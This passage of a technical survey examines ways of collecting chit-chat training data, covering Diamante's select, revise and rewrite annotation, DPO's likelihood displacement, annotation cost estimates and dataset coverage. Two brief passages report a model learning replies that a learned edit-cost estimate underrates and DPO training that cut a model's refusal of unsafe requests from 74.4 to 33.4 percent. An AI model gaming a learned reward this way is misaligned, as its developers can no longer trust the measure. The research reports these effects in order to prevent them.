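| Edit-cost learning | The number of changes the user made, as a penalty | The cost estimate may be wrong for new kinds of reply |

For edit-cost learning, the developer trains a model to predict a reply's edit cost, meaning how much a user would change it. The developer then trains the assistant to write replies with a low predicted edit cost, with a penalty for straying too far from its original behaviour. The assistant may learn to write strange replies whose edit cost the model underestimates. Misra and colleagues guard against this by using the highest edit cost consistent with the record. They analyse the method mathematically but did not test it, because calculating that edit cost is impractical.

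Their analysis of imitation starts with how far one round of edits moves the assistant's replies towards the ideal. They treat the assistant and the ideal as two probability distributions over replies. The distance between them is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no reply in common. γ (gamma) is the lowest probability, across all replies the assistant could write, that the user will edit the reply into the best possible one. After editing, the distance is at most 1 − γ times what it was before.

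If the assistant's replies are 0.8 from the ideal and γ is 0.25, the edited replies are at most 0.6 from it. If the assistant learns to imitate them perfectly and users edit its new replies in the same way, the distance falls to at most 0.45 in the second round and 0.34 in the third. If users are hesitant to edit and γ is 0.05, the upper bound after three rounds is still 0.69.

This explains why, with SFT, more data doesn't make up for partial edits. The guarantee for preference learning does not depend on γ, because the edit only has to move the reply in the right direction.

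The result requires strong assumptions. How often users change one reply into another, relative to the reverse, must exactly match how much better the second reply is. The result also assumes a single best reply, which fits chit-chat poorly. Dozens of replies to the runner would be equally good, and the chance that an annotator writes one particular sentence is close to zero. With γ near zero, the result guarantees almost nothing. It is more useful for explaining why partial edits make poor demonstrations than for predicting results for a dataset like Diamante.

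### Strong and weak editors

In the experiment by Misra and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B was the assistant and a second language model, Qwen 3 32B, played the users. Strong users applied all their style preferences when editing, while weak users applied only some. For each type of user, the training record contained 20,000 edited summaries or 10,000 edited emails. The figures below show how much a strong user edited replies to 200 new requests after training, relative to the length of the replies. Each figure is an average over three runs, and lower is better.

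| Training | Summaries, strong editors | Summaries, weak editors | Emails, strong editors | Emails, weak editors | Largest gap to the best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| SFT | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.87 |
| SFT and DPO losses combined | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.16 |
| Switching between trained models | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.16 |

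Neither SFT nor DPO was reliable alone. SFT on weak editors' summaries barely helped, as the theory predicts. DPO did well on emails whichever editors supplied the data, but on strong editors' summaries it made the assistant worse. This may be partly because DPO models tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit. The researchers cut off long repetitions before measuring the edits, so these models probably look better in the table than they would to a real user.

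Adding the two losses worked much better for summaries. With strong editors' data, the amount of editing fell to 0.21, less than half the amount with SFT. With weak editors' emails, however, it was no better than no training. Diamante also combines an imitation loss with a preference loss, but it trains a scorer instead of using DPO.

The method in the last row keeps the models trained with SFT, with DPO and with both losses, and chooses which one replies during use. It tries each model once, then favours the one whose replies have needed the fewest changes, while occasionally returning to those it has tried less. It did not have the best result on any of the four sets of edits, because it uses weaker models for some turns. But it avoided the worst failures, and its largest gap to the best method was smaller than any other method's, though only slightly smaller than that of the combined losses.

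The pattern mostly held when a different language model, Llama 3.3 70B, acted as the user, so it doesn't depend on one simulated user. But no people took part, and moving from one human annotator to another is probably harder. The experiment supports using both losses, but it doesn't show how much improvement they would produce with real edits.

### When DPO makes the better reply less likely

Despite its problems, DPO has an attraction for developers. It changes the probabilities with which a model writes, so the trained chatbot doesn't need to write 20 replies and choose one. Its loss for a pair of replies is:

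DPO loss = −log σ( β × ( log( p(A) / q(A) ) − log( p(B) / q(B) ) ) )

A is the preferred reply and B is the other one. Their probabilities are p(A) and p(B) under the model being trained, and q(A) and q(B) under the model before this training. The constant β sets how much a change in probability counts. The formula has the same form as a single comparison in Diamante's preference loss, but uses β times the change in a reply's log probability as the reply's score.

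As with Diamante's scores, only the difference between the two replies affects the loss, and here this can cause harm. Suppose the log probabilities of A and B start at −20 and −18, and training changes them to −25 and −40. With β at 0.1, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.17, so training appears to be going well. But A, the preferred reply, is now about 150 times less likely than before. The loss fell because B's probability dropped even further, and the probability both replies lost went to replies outside the pair.

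Training with DPO can make the preferred answer less likely, an effect known as likelihood displacement. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, produced it by asking language models whether they agreed with a statement and using DPO to make them prefer one single-word answer to another. When they trained OLMo-1B, a small model, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, averaged over ten runs. "Yes" was among the answers whose probability rose most.

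Displacement is sometimes harmless. When Llama 3 8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but much of the lost probability went to variants such as lowercase "yes". Displacement can also be dangerous. In a larger experiment, preference training intended to make a Llama 3 model refuse unsafe requests lowered its refusal rate from 74.4 percent to 33.4 percent.

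The researchers explain this through the model's hidden embeddings, the numbers with which it represents the text so far. If two replies have similar embeddings, a training step that makes one less likely tends to make the other less likely too. To measure the risk for a pair, the researchers add up the embeddings along each reply, take the inner product of the two sums, and subtract the squared length of the preferred reply's sum. A higher result means that the replies are more similar in the way that causes this problem. For example, if each sum had only two numbers, a preferred reply at (3, 1) and another at (3, 0) would give 9 − 10 = −1. Moving the other reply to (0, 2) would give 2 − 10 = −8, a safer pair.

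Revisions are an obvious source of such pairs. The final reply in the cat conversation shares a whole clause with its source candidate, and an annotator might change only "can" to "can't". Comparing a revised reply with its source may be the least suitable comparison in the record for DPO, even though it is the clearest for a human reader.

A developer has several remedies:

- **Filter the pairs.** Razin and colleagues removed the pairs with the highest similarity scores, which prevented the loss of refusals. Simpler measures of shared wording did not identify the harmful pairs well, so removing every light edit is a poor substitute.
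- **Add an imitation loss.** This rewards the model for keeping the preferred reply likely. DPO-Positive, a variant that Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, is one of several methods that add a term of this kind. In the refusal experiment, adding an SFT term worked less well than filtering.
- **Train a scorer instead.** Diamante's preference loss changes scores rather than writing probabilities, and its imitation loss always pushes the final reply up. It therefore has no direct way to lower the probability of the reply it is supposed to teach.

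Filtering out the pairs that compare a revised reply with its source would remove little data. In the count for Diamante, they make up only 41 of 682 pairs, about 6 percent. But they are the only pairs that isolate what an annotator changed, so a developer should try an imitation loss or a scorer before discarding them.

### Edits to highlighted passages

Small edits can be very good training data if the loss suits them. For *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), four annotators read long answers that Llama 3.1 8B had written about reviews, news stories, encyclopedia pages and research papers. They highlighted passages and explained why they liked or disliked them. The model then revised its answer one disliked passage at a time, from beginning to end.

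An answer with five disliked passages produced six versions, and each later version was treated as better than the one before. The 277 answers yielded 1,303 pairs of consecutive versions. The researchers compared training on these pairs with several simpler uses of the annotations, each of which provided 277 pairs. They rated the models on the Elo scale used in chess, where a 100-point lead means winning about 64 percent of comparisons.

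| Training data | Pairs | Elo from human judges | Elo from a model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1383 | 1355 |
| SFT on the fully revised answers | – | 1377 | 1353 |
| Preferred answer over another answer | 277 | 1465 | 1376 |
| First revision over the original | 277 | 1525 | 1435 |
| Full revision over the original | 277 | 1612 | 1617 |
| Each version over the one before, reduced sample | 277 | 1620 | 1602 |
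| Each version over the one before | 1,303 | 1634 | 1629 |

Training on all the neighbouring versions beat ordinary comparisons by 169 points, or a win rate of about 73 percent. It did not clearly beat training on full revisions. The 22-point difference could easily be due to chance, since the human ratings came from 263 comparisons on 40 prompts. Having nearly five times as many pairs made little difference, which fits the warning that many pairs from one annotated reply contain less information than the same number of pairs from separate replies.

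Annotators took 455 seconds on average to highlight passages and compare two answers, only 9 percent longer than to compare them without highlighting, because they had to read both answers closely anyway.

The researchers ran into the same trouble with DPO, which sometimes failed catastrophically on neighbouring versions. They therefore tried four losses for every kind of pair and kept the one that did best on separate validation data. DPO did best only for ordinary comparisons between two answers. APO-down, a method meant for pairs that differ in small ways, did best for every kind of revision. The result depends partly on the choice of loss, and a developer who trained on the 1,303 pairs with DPO alone might have concluded that small edits don't work.

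It is also unclear whether every step was an improvement. The paper points out that a half-revised answer can be inconsistent in style or purpose, and so worse than either the original or the finished version. Chit-chat replies are too short for this to matter much, but a reply can still get worse when an annotator corrects one fault and makes another stand out.

Llama wrote both replies in every pair, and people only pointed out what was wrong. The model therefore could not learn to recognise human wording, but training still improved it. This matters for Diamante because it makes it more plausible that revisions teach something about quality as well as authorship. However, this evidence comes from long, document-based answers, and a direct test on chit-chat would still need pairs in which the same author wrote both replies.

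## Cost and quality compared with writing replies from scratch

Lu and colleagues present Diamante as an efficient way to collect conversations because, they reason, accepting or amending a candidate takes less effort than composing a reply. This sounds plausible, but it leaves out the time annotators spend reading the candidates. They also don't report how long accepting, amending or composing took, and no group of annotators wrote conversations without candidates.

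### A simple cost model

An annotator who writes unaided reads the conversation and types a reply. With candidates on the screen she has to read those too, and she may still end up writing the reply herself. She reads the conversation either way, so a comparison can ignore that part:

time per reply = reading time + (share revised × revising time) + (share rewritten × writing time)

Reading time includes both reading the candidates and deciding what to do with them. The formula leaves out the time to select one, which takes only a click.

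In Diamante, annotators revised 41 percent of utterances and rewrote another 41 percent. The times in the following example are illustrative, not measured. Suppose a reply takes 30 seconds to write and 12 to revise, and the candidates take 10 seconds to read:

10 + (0.41 × 12) + (0.41 × 30) = 27.2 seconds

If reading takes 10 seconds, having annotators select or amend candidate replies is 9 percent faster than having them write every reply. If reading takes 15 seconds, the total is 32.2 seconds, which is slower than writing without help. The two methods take the same time when reading takes 12.8 seconds.

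The seven candidates in the cat conversation contain 66 words in English translation. In *An Exploration of Post-Editing Effectiveness in Text Summarization* (Lai, Smith-Renner and colleagues, 2022), 72 participants with writing experience read 358 words a minute on average. At that speed, reading 66 words takes 11 seconds. An annotator who reads every candidate once and decides instantly would therefore save less than two seconds per reply, and one who goes back to compare two candidates would probably save nothing.

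Changing the other assumptions matters too.

| Assumptions | Reading | Revising | Revised / rewritten | Seconds per reply | Compared with 30 seconds unaided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick reading | 10 | 12 | 41% / 41% | 27.2 | −9% |
| Slow reading | 15 | 12 | 41% / 41% | 32.2 | +7% |
| Heavy revisions | 10 | 24 | 41% / 41% | 32.1 | +7% |
| Fewer candidates, same shares | 5 | 12 | 41% / 41% | 22.2 | −26% |
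| Better candidates | 10 | 12 | 30% / 20% | 19.6 | −35% |

The heavy revisions are plausible. The editors who changed about 70 percent of each text for Artemova and colleagues said in a survey that they also checked facts, restructured, corrected grammar and reread the result, sometimes aloud. Few people would do all this for a one-line chat reply, but even a short revision takes time to plan.

The biggest saving in the table comes from better candidates. If annotators selected half of the replies unchanged, they would spend about a third less time than people writing from scratch. Annotators selected PLATO-XL's candidates unchanged on only 18 percent of turns, so a current model would probably make the method much cheaper than it was in 2022.

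For a dataset of Diamante's size, with about 91,000 replies after the openings, saving 2.8 seconds per reply would save roughly 70 hours of work, or about half an hour for each of the 147 annotators. A developer could easily spend more than 70 hours building the interface, writing guidelines for three actions instead of one and keeping a large model running while people work. A saving of this size wouldn't justify the method by itself.

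However, the method also produces preferences. If a developer needs both demonstrations and human comparisons, writing from scratch takes 30 seconds for the reply and at least 11 more for reading and judging the candidates. That is at least 41 seconds in total, so the method's 28 seconds saves at least 13. The saving shrinks if the developer accepts automatic pairs like those Lu and colleagues made from DuSinc, because nobody has to read the losing replies.

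A project can replace the invented times with its own measurements. If it withholds candidates on randomly chosen turns to detect anchoring, those turns can also serve as the control group that Diamante lacked. The developer only has to compare how long annotators take with and without candidates.

### Paying for work that nobody can use

Developers have to pay annotators even for rejected replies, so the cost per usable reply is the cost per reply divided by the share that pass checking. If 20 percent fail, each usable reply costs 25 percent more than if all had passed.

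For a labelling task in *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, Hartmann (2026) asked people to decide whether "they" in a Reddit comment referred to a group, to a person in general or to one specific person. Crowdworkers who described themselves as having expertise in English cost $40.98 per 100 labels. After Hartmann excluded 23 of the 41 crowdworkers, the price rose to $93.33 per 100 usable labels. Students he had recruited at his own university cost $68.75 per 100, which was more than the crowdworkers' original price but less than their price per 100 usable labels.

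The selection rule partly determined this result. Hartmann first excluded people who did worse than chance on questions that required looking up the surrounding discussion, then kept only the more accurate half of the rest, so at least half of the workers would fail however good they were. By another of his measures, the cost of 100 correct labels, the crowdworkers were cheaper than the students, at $59.82 compared with $85.13. The example doesn't establish 56 percent as a typical discard rate, least of all for writing replies, but it shows how much a strict quality rule can change a price.

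The question-writing experiment in *Models in the Loop* (Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues, 2021) had a milder outcome. Of its 1,931 crowdworkers, 1,559 contributed to the final datasets. Three other workers checked each question, and the researchers removed the work of anyone with fewer than 80 percent valid questions.

Discarded replies raise the cost of both methods, but they change the comparison only if one method loses a larger share of its work. In the illustrative example, annotators with candidates take 27.2 seconds per reply instead of 30, so the saving disappears if checkers reject 10 percent of their replies and none of the unaided ones. Candidates could raise or lower the rejection rate. They may help a tired annotator avoid an incoherent reply, but they also let a careless one submit a conversation without reading it.

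### Questions written with and without suggestions

The experiment by Bartolo and colleagues is the best evidence on annotation time, because they assigned workers to conditions at random and measured how useful the resulting data was for training. Workers read a short passage from Wikipedia, wrote five questions about it and highlighted the answer to each. Some wrote unaided, while others could highlight an answer and request a suggested question, which they could approve, modify or reject. The researchers paid the same base rate in every condition, collected 2,000 valid questions in each and trained a question-answering model on each set.

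They also varied which suggestions the workers saw. One version showed those to which the generating model assigned the highest probability. Another started with questions that a strong question-answering model got wrong, and a third started with questions on which that model's uncertainty was highest. The scores below measure, out of 100, how much the trained model's answers overlap with the correct ones.

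| Suggestions | Median seconds per question | Score on a standard test | Score on tests from other domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.2 | 85.7 | 52.0 |
| Most probable | 37.5 | 85.5 | 53.6 |
| Answered wrongly by another model | 55.6 | 84.7 | 54.3 |
| Other model uncertain | 63.1 | 83.2 | 53.2 |

Workers took 34 percent less time with the most probable suggestions, and the resulting data was about as useful on these tests. On three sets of deliberately difficult questions, scores were 0.8 to 3 points lower. The harder suggestions saved little or no time, presumably because they needed more thought or repair.

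The time saved also depended on the workers' goal. In a second set of conditions, workers earned a bonus for each valid question that the question-answering model failed to answer. Unaided workers took a median of 61.5 seconds. With suggested questions, the median ranged from 53.6 to 72.1 seconds and was higher than without help in six of the nine versions. Workers were reliably faster only when the system also suggested the answer, which brought the median down to between 38.5 and 57.6 seconds.

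Time per question can be a misleading measure here, because most of the questions didn't fool the model. Unaided workers needed about 81 minutes for each question that did, compared with about 11 minutes for workers using the best version, which suggested both the answer and a difficult question. Similarly, for a chit-chat project that wants replies people enjoy, the time per engaging reply matters more than the time per reply. Candidates that save no typing could still be worthwhile if they give annotators better ideas.

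This experiment is more relevant than most because a question is about as long as a chat reply. But workers saw suggestions one at a time and only on request, whereas Diamante showed seven candidates on every turn. Workers therefore spent time reading suggestions only when they expected it to help. In the versions with the most probable suggestions, they asked for an average of 0.67 per question, so they wrote at least a third of their questions without asking for any.

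A chit-chat project could copy this by hiding the candidates behind a button. Annotators with a reply in mind would type it straight away, and only those who were stuck would read the list. This would save reading time, but the developer would get no human preferences from turns where nobody opened the list.

### Filtering conversations that a model has written

The closest case in subject matter is a Korean chatbot that phones older people who live alone. In *Building a Role Specified Open-Domain Dialogue System Leveraging Large-Scale Language Models*, Bae, Kwak and colleagues (2022) wanted it to chat naturally while following a set of rules. For example, it had to be polite, it couldn't offer to visit because it has no body, and it couldn't comment on today's weather unless the user mentioned it first.

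The researchers started with 250 example conversations written by people. They gave a large language model an outline of the chatbot's role and one example, and the model wrote both sides of a new conversation. It produced 25,000 conversations this way. Annotators then read each one and marked the chatbot's first mistake. The turns before the mistake became demonstrations, the marked reply became an example of what to avoid, and the researchers discarded everything after it.

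Annotating a conversation took about 88 seconds and writing one took about 1,170, so filtering appears to be 13 times faster per conversation. That figure does not account for discarded turns. Only 30.4 percent of the generated turns survived, and nearly 30 percent of the conversations had no turns left. The time spent per surviving turn can be estimated from the sizes of the datasets.

| Unit | Filtering | Writing | Writing time divided by filtering time |
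|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 88 seconds | 1,170 seconds | 13.3 |
| Turn kept | 14 seconds | 75 seconds | 5.3 |
| Distinct chatbot reply kept | 61 seconds | 162 seconds | 2.7 |

The second and third rows assume that the 250 example conversations took as long to write as the reported average. The advantage of filtering falls to about five times because so many turns are thrown away, and then to less than three because the model often has the chatbot repeat itself. Even this may be too favourable, because Bae and colleagues had several crowdworkers annotate the same data to catch faults that one person might miss. If the 88 seconds cover one annotator's work and each conversation needs two annotators, filtering takes only a quarter less time per distinct reply than writing.

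These figures also help check the reading time in the cost model. Annotators spent about 4 seconds on each turn if they read every conversation to the end, or about 12 if they stopped at the first mistake. They had to check the chatbot's turns against detailed rules, which is slower than deciding whether a reply is pleasant. But they were reading one reply at a time, so the 10 seconds allowed for seven candidates in the cost model may be too short.

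Filtering removes bad turns without repairing them. If a chatbot offers to come over for a walk on the fourth turn, the annotator can't change this to a question about whether the user has been out for a walk, and the rest of the conversation is lost. When annotators select or amend replies during the conversation, every later turn follows from a reply that someone has approved. This takes more attention per turn than filtering but keeps far more of the turns.

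Bae and colleagues used a version of this in a later phase. Annotators chatted with the trained system and pressed a "Fix" button whenever its reply was inappropriate, and a large language model supplied another. They could press it again until a reply was acceptable, so they never had to write the chatbot's side. This produced 1,623 conversations, and further training on them lowered the share of inappropriate replies from 2.6 to 2.0 percent. A chit-chat project could offer the same button before asking annotators to rewrite, although annotators who already know what to say will probably type it faster than they can read another suggestion.

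The researchers also suggest a way to reduce the filtering people have to do. They trained a classifier to detect inappropriate replies, and it reached 87 percent accuracy with a tenth of the training data and 92 percent with all of it. A developer could therefore have people annotate the first few thousand conversations, train a classifier on their annotations, and use it to remove obvious failures before anyone reads the rest.

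The large language model gave inappropriate replies 36 percent of the time when it had only the role description and an example. After SFT on the turns that survived filtering, the figure was under 5 percent. The filtered conversations were cheap and useful, but the researchers did not train a model on handwritten conversations that cost the same amount, so the experiment does not show whether filtered conversations are better value.

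### Edited translations and summaries

Translators have worked with machine drafts for much longer than dialogue annotators have, and the language industry calls correcting these drafts post-editing. In *The Efficacy of Human Post-Editing for Language Translation*, Green, Heer and Manning (2013) tested it on expert translators working from English into Arabic, French and German, using 27 Wikipedia sentences, some easy and some hard. Each translator worked on one block of sentences unaided and on another with drafts from Google Translate, which they could submit, change or delete. No translator saw the same sentence twice, and the researchers assigned sentences to the two conditions at random.

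Post-editing was faster in all three languages and also improved translation quality, which surprised the researchers. Translators given a draft typed less and paused for a larger share of the time. This fits the cost model, in which suggestions replace some writing with reading and deciding.

Green and colleagues review earlier results, which varied widely. Autodesk, a software company, reported that post-editing cut translation time by an average of 74 percent, and Adobe found savings of 22 to 51 percent on a small job and 40 to 45 percent on a large one. At Adobe, some machine-translated sentences needed no changes while others had to be retranslated from scratch, a difference much like that between selecting a reply and rewriting it. Translators at the translation company Tilde also worked faster, but every one of them made more errors. In an older experiment that required translators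 to describe their thoughts aloud, post-editing took 7 percent less time on paper but 20 percent more on a computer screen.

The savings for chit-chat are probably smaller than these. A translator conveys someone else's meaning, so a competent draft contains most of what the final text needs. In a conversation, the annotator may want to say something that none of the candidates contains, however fluent they are. Translators also read one draft instead of seven, and they worked on sentences of about 22 words, which take longer to type than the average Diamante utterance.

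The evidence from summarisation is less encouraging. Lai and colleagues asked 72 participants to summarise ten texts each, either news articles or Reddit posts about embarrassing mistakes. One group wrote unaided, another edited summaries written by a language model, and the third edited summaries written by people. Neither editing group knew where its drafts came from. Other people rated the results for coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality.

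On the Reddit posts, participants improved the drafts they received, but raters still preferred summaries that people had written unaided. The difference was statistically significant for both kinds of draft. On the news articles, unaided summaries again received the highest average rating, although the difference could have been due to chance. The paper describes post-editing as just as good in that case, but with only 12 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference.

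The human drafts for the Reddit posts were short summaries that the posters had added themselves, and raters liked these even less than the language model's drafts. Participants who edited them also fell further behind the unaided writers in quality. Evidently, a weak draft can lower the quality of the final text even when an experienced writer is free to replace it, as anchoring would predict.

Whether candidate replies help can depend on how much the annotator knows about the subject. Lai and colleagues found that drafts helped participants who didn't know much about the subject, but hindered them when the drafts contained false information. In conversations about a television series or a local football team, an annotator who knows nothing about the subject will probably write a better reply with candidates, but she is also the least likely to notice when a candidate names the wrong actor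 or gives the wrong score.

How much time editing saves also depends on the editor. Lai and colleagues describe an earlier study in which three physicians edited medical notes faster than they wrote them from scratch, and faster still when a colleague rather than a machine had written the draft. One physician corrected only substantial faults, while another edited the machine's notes extensively. Two dialogue annotators given the same candidates and guidelines could differ in much the same way, so the average time saved may combine large savings for some people with losses for others.

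### How Diamante's replies were rated

Diamante has no comparison with unaided writing, but it does compare people with models. In their static evaluation, Lu and colleagues had the original PLATO-XL and the trained version each reply to 100 contexts from the test set. Crowdworkers rated these replies and the annotator's final reply on the same scale as the self-chats.

| Reply | Engagingness | Safety | Informativeness | Coherence |
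|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLATO-XL | 1.56 | 1.87 | 1.61 | 1.73 |
| Annotator | 1.83 | 1.92 | 1.87 | 1.88 |
| PLATO-XL with joint training on Diamante | 1.93 | 1.96 | 1.91 | 1.90 |

The model scored slightly higher than the annotators whose replies it had learned from. Lu and colleagues examined the 14 cases in which it was rated more engaging and offered two explanations. Annotators find it hard to write an attractive reply on every turn of a long conversation. The model also generates a batch of replies and sends the one its preference scorer ranks highest.

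The second explanation makes the result seem less paradoxical. Imitation alone would tend to reproduce the dull demonstrations along with the good ones, but the scorer can filter out dull replies.

The difference is also small. If every score was a whole number, the averages imply that at least 79 of the 100 pairs were ties. The annotator's reply was more engaging in two to seven pairs, and the model's in 14. Most replies on both sides already had the maximum score, so the scale could do little to distinguish good replies from excellent ones. Lu and colleagues report that the trained model's improvement over the original PLATO-XL was statistically significant. They describe its performance against the annotators as "competitive or slightly better", but do not claim that this lead was significant.

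Annotators had selected or revised one of PLATO-XL's candidates for 59 percent of the replies in the test set, so the human scores partly reflect the model's own text. Even when they rewrote a reply, they had first seen seven candidates. The result therefore doesn't show that the model beats human writing. People writing unaided might have done better, as they did with the Reddit summaries, or worse.

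The contexts may also have affected the results, since neither model had to recover from its own earlier mistakes. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of context can bias such tests, so they added the self-chats.

Automatic measures would have shown almost none of the improvement. Training made the models' replies much more engaging, but their BLEU score rose only from 5.87 to 6.31. BLEU measures how many short word sequences a text shares with a reference, in this case the replies annotators wrote in the same situations. A developer comparing two ways of collecting data should therefore have people judge the resulting chatbots instead of measuring how closely their replies match handwritten ones.

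The Korean project has a human benchmark closer to unaided conversation. Bae and colleagues transcribed 100 phone calls in which workers played the chatbot's part, and compared them with 100 typed chats between crowdworkers and the team's best system. Raters found 95.5 percent of the human replies sensible and 83.0 percent specific to the conversation, compared with 94.0 and 77.5 percent for the system. The human lead, which was mainly in specificity, may come partly from comparing speech with typed text.

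### When annotators stop improving candidates

As models improve, annotators have less to correct. At some point, the developer is paying for edits that change the wording of replies but don't make them better on average.

In *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's researchers examined 180 examples, comparing demonstrations written by people with replies from a model trained on such demonstrations. They found that the model's replies were often as good, and concluded that the annotation budget was better spent on having annotators compare replies. This was an informal check of one company's data, but it helps explain why the developers of general assistants moved towards ranking and came to treat editing as an extra step.

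A more direct test comes from OpenAI's *HealthBench* (2025), which grades replies to health questions against criteria that physicians wrote. For comparison, physicians also wrote replies, some unaided and others after seeing replies from OpenAI's models. Physicians improved on the replies from September 2024 models but not on those from April 2025 models. Physicians who worked unaided scored lower than both sets of models.

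The change took only about seven months, which suggests that a project should keep checking whether its annotators' edits help. But the grading rewards replies that cover many listed points, and a model can write a long, thorough reply more easily than a busy physician can. Small talk has no such list, and a reply that covered everything would be tiresome, so the results are a poor guide to when people will no longer be able to improve a model's chit-chat.

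In 2026, Hartmann found a similar result in labelling. The most accurate of more than 40 language model configurations labelled 94.5 percent of the pronouns correctly. A majority vote of 48 people got 86.2 percent, and the 20 people he had selected for their accuracy averaged 78.5 percent. Only one of the 73 participants beat the best model, scoring 95.7 percent on the smaller set of examples that this person annotated.

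These figures give a rough idea of what would happen if the selected annotators corrected the model's labels using only their own judgement. The model is wrong on 5.5 percent of the examples, so an annotator could fix at most that many labels. Her accuracy is 16 percentage points lower than the model's, so she would also replace correct labels with wrong ones on at least 16 percent of the examples. Of the examples that only one of them gets right, she would be right on about a fifth at best, so most of her corrections would make the labels worse.

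The exceptional participant shows that whether corrections improve the candidates depends on who makes them. Even if a project's average annotator no longer improves the candidates, a few annotators may still do so, and the blind comparisons that expose cosmetic edits can also identify these people. The project could then ask everyone to select replies, which still provides preferences, and pay only the best writers to revise or rewrite.

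The people in Hartmann's experiment also exposed an inconsistency in his instructions through their comments, a contribution that accuracy does not measure. The instructions classed "everyone" and "no one" as plural, but many participants treated these words as referring to people in general, which agreed with another part of the instructions. This counted as an error under the answer key, but Hartmann revised his categories in response to the comments. The models mostly applied the instructions as written. In a dialogue project, annotators who keep changing the same kind of reply may likewise have found a fault in the guidelines, and correcting the guidelines once takes less work than correcting the replies one at a time.

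Unlike medicine and pronouns, chit-chat has no correct answer to converge on. An annotator may prefer her own anecdote to a candidate that nobody would call wrong, and readers may agree with her. Blind comparisons can test whether they do, and can also show how much work each improvement takes. Suppose a revision takes 12 seconds, and readers prefer the revised reply in 60 percent of comparisons and the original in 40 percent. Every 100 revisions then produce 20 more wins than losses, so each net improvement takes a minute of work. If the split is 52 to 48, it takes five minutes.

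Diamante may have come close to this point after a single round. The trained model's replies were rated slightly above the annotators', so annotators would have had less to improve if it had generated the candidates for a second round. Its replies still weren't perfect, though, and annotators starting from better candidates might have produced better replies than they did the first time. Lu and colleagues describe only one round of collection, so they can't say how often annotators would have left the new candidates unchanged.

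## What the collected conversations cover and what they miss

Rating replies one at a time can't show what a dataset lacks. Every reply in Diamante could be excellent, and a chatbot trained on it could still handle bereavement badly if no annotator wrote a conversation about it. Coverage has at least four parts, and a dataset can be broad in one and narrow in another.

| Coverage of | Example of a gap | What Lu and colleagues report for Diamante |
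|---|---|---|
| Topics | Hardly any conversations about money | The share of conversations in each of the larger topic categories |
| Situations | Many conversations about health, none with someone who is frightened | Very little apart from length |
| Kinds of reply | Sympathy that always comes with advice | Two measures of word variety |
| People | No annotators over 60 | 147 annotators from one company, with at least a high-school education |

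### How far each action can reach

Zhang and colleagues at Meta give the example of someone who tells a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some users would want a reply that draws on their faith, while others would prefer a secular one about healing taking time. If the model offers only secular replies, users' choices can't show that some of them wanted a religious one.

Suppose all seven candidate replies to this message in a Diamante conversation are secular. A religious annotator who selects the kindest one expresses a real preference, but only among secular replies, because selecting can't add a reply that the model didn't offer.

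An annotator who can revise a candidate reply has a little more freedom than one who can only select. She could change "I'm so sorry. Give yourself time" to "I'm so sorry. I'll pray for you both." She is less likely to turn it into a question about what the dead person was like, because people revise a candidate to keep part of it.

Rewriting is the only option that lets an annotator give any reply she wants. When the other speaker is grieving, she could ask for a story about the person who died, offer to come to the funeral or suggest lighting incense together. Even then, anchoring may keep her close to the seven candidate replies she has just read. Most of Diamante's final replies started from a candidate that PLATO-XL generated.

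Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India to find out how often models fail to offer what people want. Each person chose among four replies to each of 20 everyday prompts. The researchers had hand-picked three of the replies, two with opposing values and one balanced, and the fourth was a language model's default answer. People's choices varied widely within every country. The replies that 21 models wrote in English matched the values of only 41 percent of people.

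This gap also limits training. Models trained on deliberately varied candidates beat the originals in around 70 to 90 percent of comparisons, while those trained on independent samples won only about as often as chance. A language model made the choices in this part of the experiment, and the survey didn't include China, so the figures can't be applied directly to Diamante. But they show that annotators who can only select replies can't make up for a narrow set of candidates.

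### Topics and annotators

Lu and colleagues ran Diamante's conversations through Baidu's automatic topic tagger and found that they covered all 26 of its main categories. Society was the largest at 23 percent, followed by entertainment at 11 percent, people at 10 percent, and both education and food and drink at 8 percent each. The researchers consider this spread typical of daily life.

Pets, which presumably includes the cat conversation, accounts for only 1 percent, or about 70 conversations. The 15 categories labeled in the published chart add up to 91 percent, so the other 11 share about 9 percent, an average of roughly 55 conversations each.

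A category counts as covered if it contains a single conversation, so covering all 26 categories is a weak claim. Lu and colleagues don't report how accurate the tagger is on casual conversation. They also don't compare the categories' shares with what people discuss with a real chatbot, so it's hard to tell whether 4 percent for health is too little.

Topic shares are even less useful for judging which situations the conversations cover. The runner with aching legs and someone waiting for a biopsy result could both fall under health, but they need very different replies. If a developer cares about ten situations, such as comforting, teasing and disagreeing, the 26 topics give 260 combinations of topic and situation. Spread evenly, Diamante's 6,838 conversations would include 26 for each combination, but there would be only seven pet conversations for each situation. Some situations are probably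 missing altogether, such as asking how last week's exam went, because the conversations are short and nothing suggests that any of them continues an earlier one.

Even less is known about the annotators. Their company withheld most personal details, and Lu and colleagues don't report where the annotators lived. The researchers acknowledge that the model may inherit the biases of the people who provided the feedback.

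Without knowing the annotators' regions, a developer can't check whose habits the chatbot learned, which matters for small talk. In one of the paper's examples, the trained model discusses hot pot with itself. One speaker loves wide noodles in it, while the other has never tried them and wonders whether northern hot pots leave them out. People from different parts of China could disagree about which reply is most natural.

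### Measuring word variety

Distinct-1 and Distinct-2 measure how much a set of replies repeats itself. Distinct-1 is the number of different words divided by the total number of words, and Distinct-2 does the same for pairs of neighbouring words. The replies "I like noodles" and "I like hot noodles" together contain seven words, four of them different, so Distinct-1 is 57 percent. They contain five neighbouring pairs, four of them different, so Distinct-2 is 80 percent.

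Lu and colleagues report these scores for the replies in their static evaluation:

| Replies | Distinct-1 | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 33.35 | 82.25 |
| PLATO-XL | 32.78 | 79.21 |
| PLATO-XL with joint training on Diamante | 28.47 | 77.61 |

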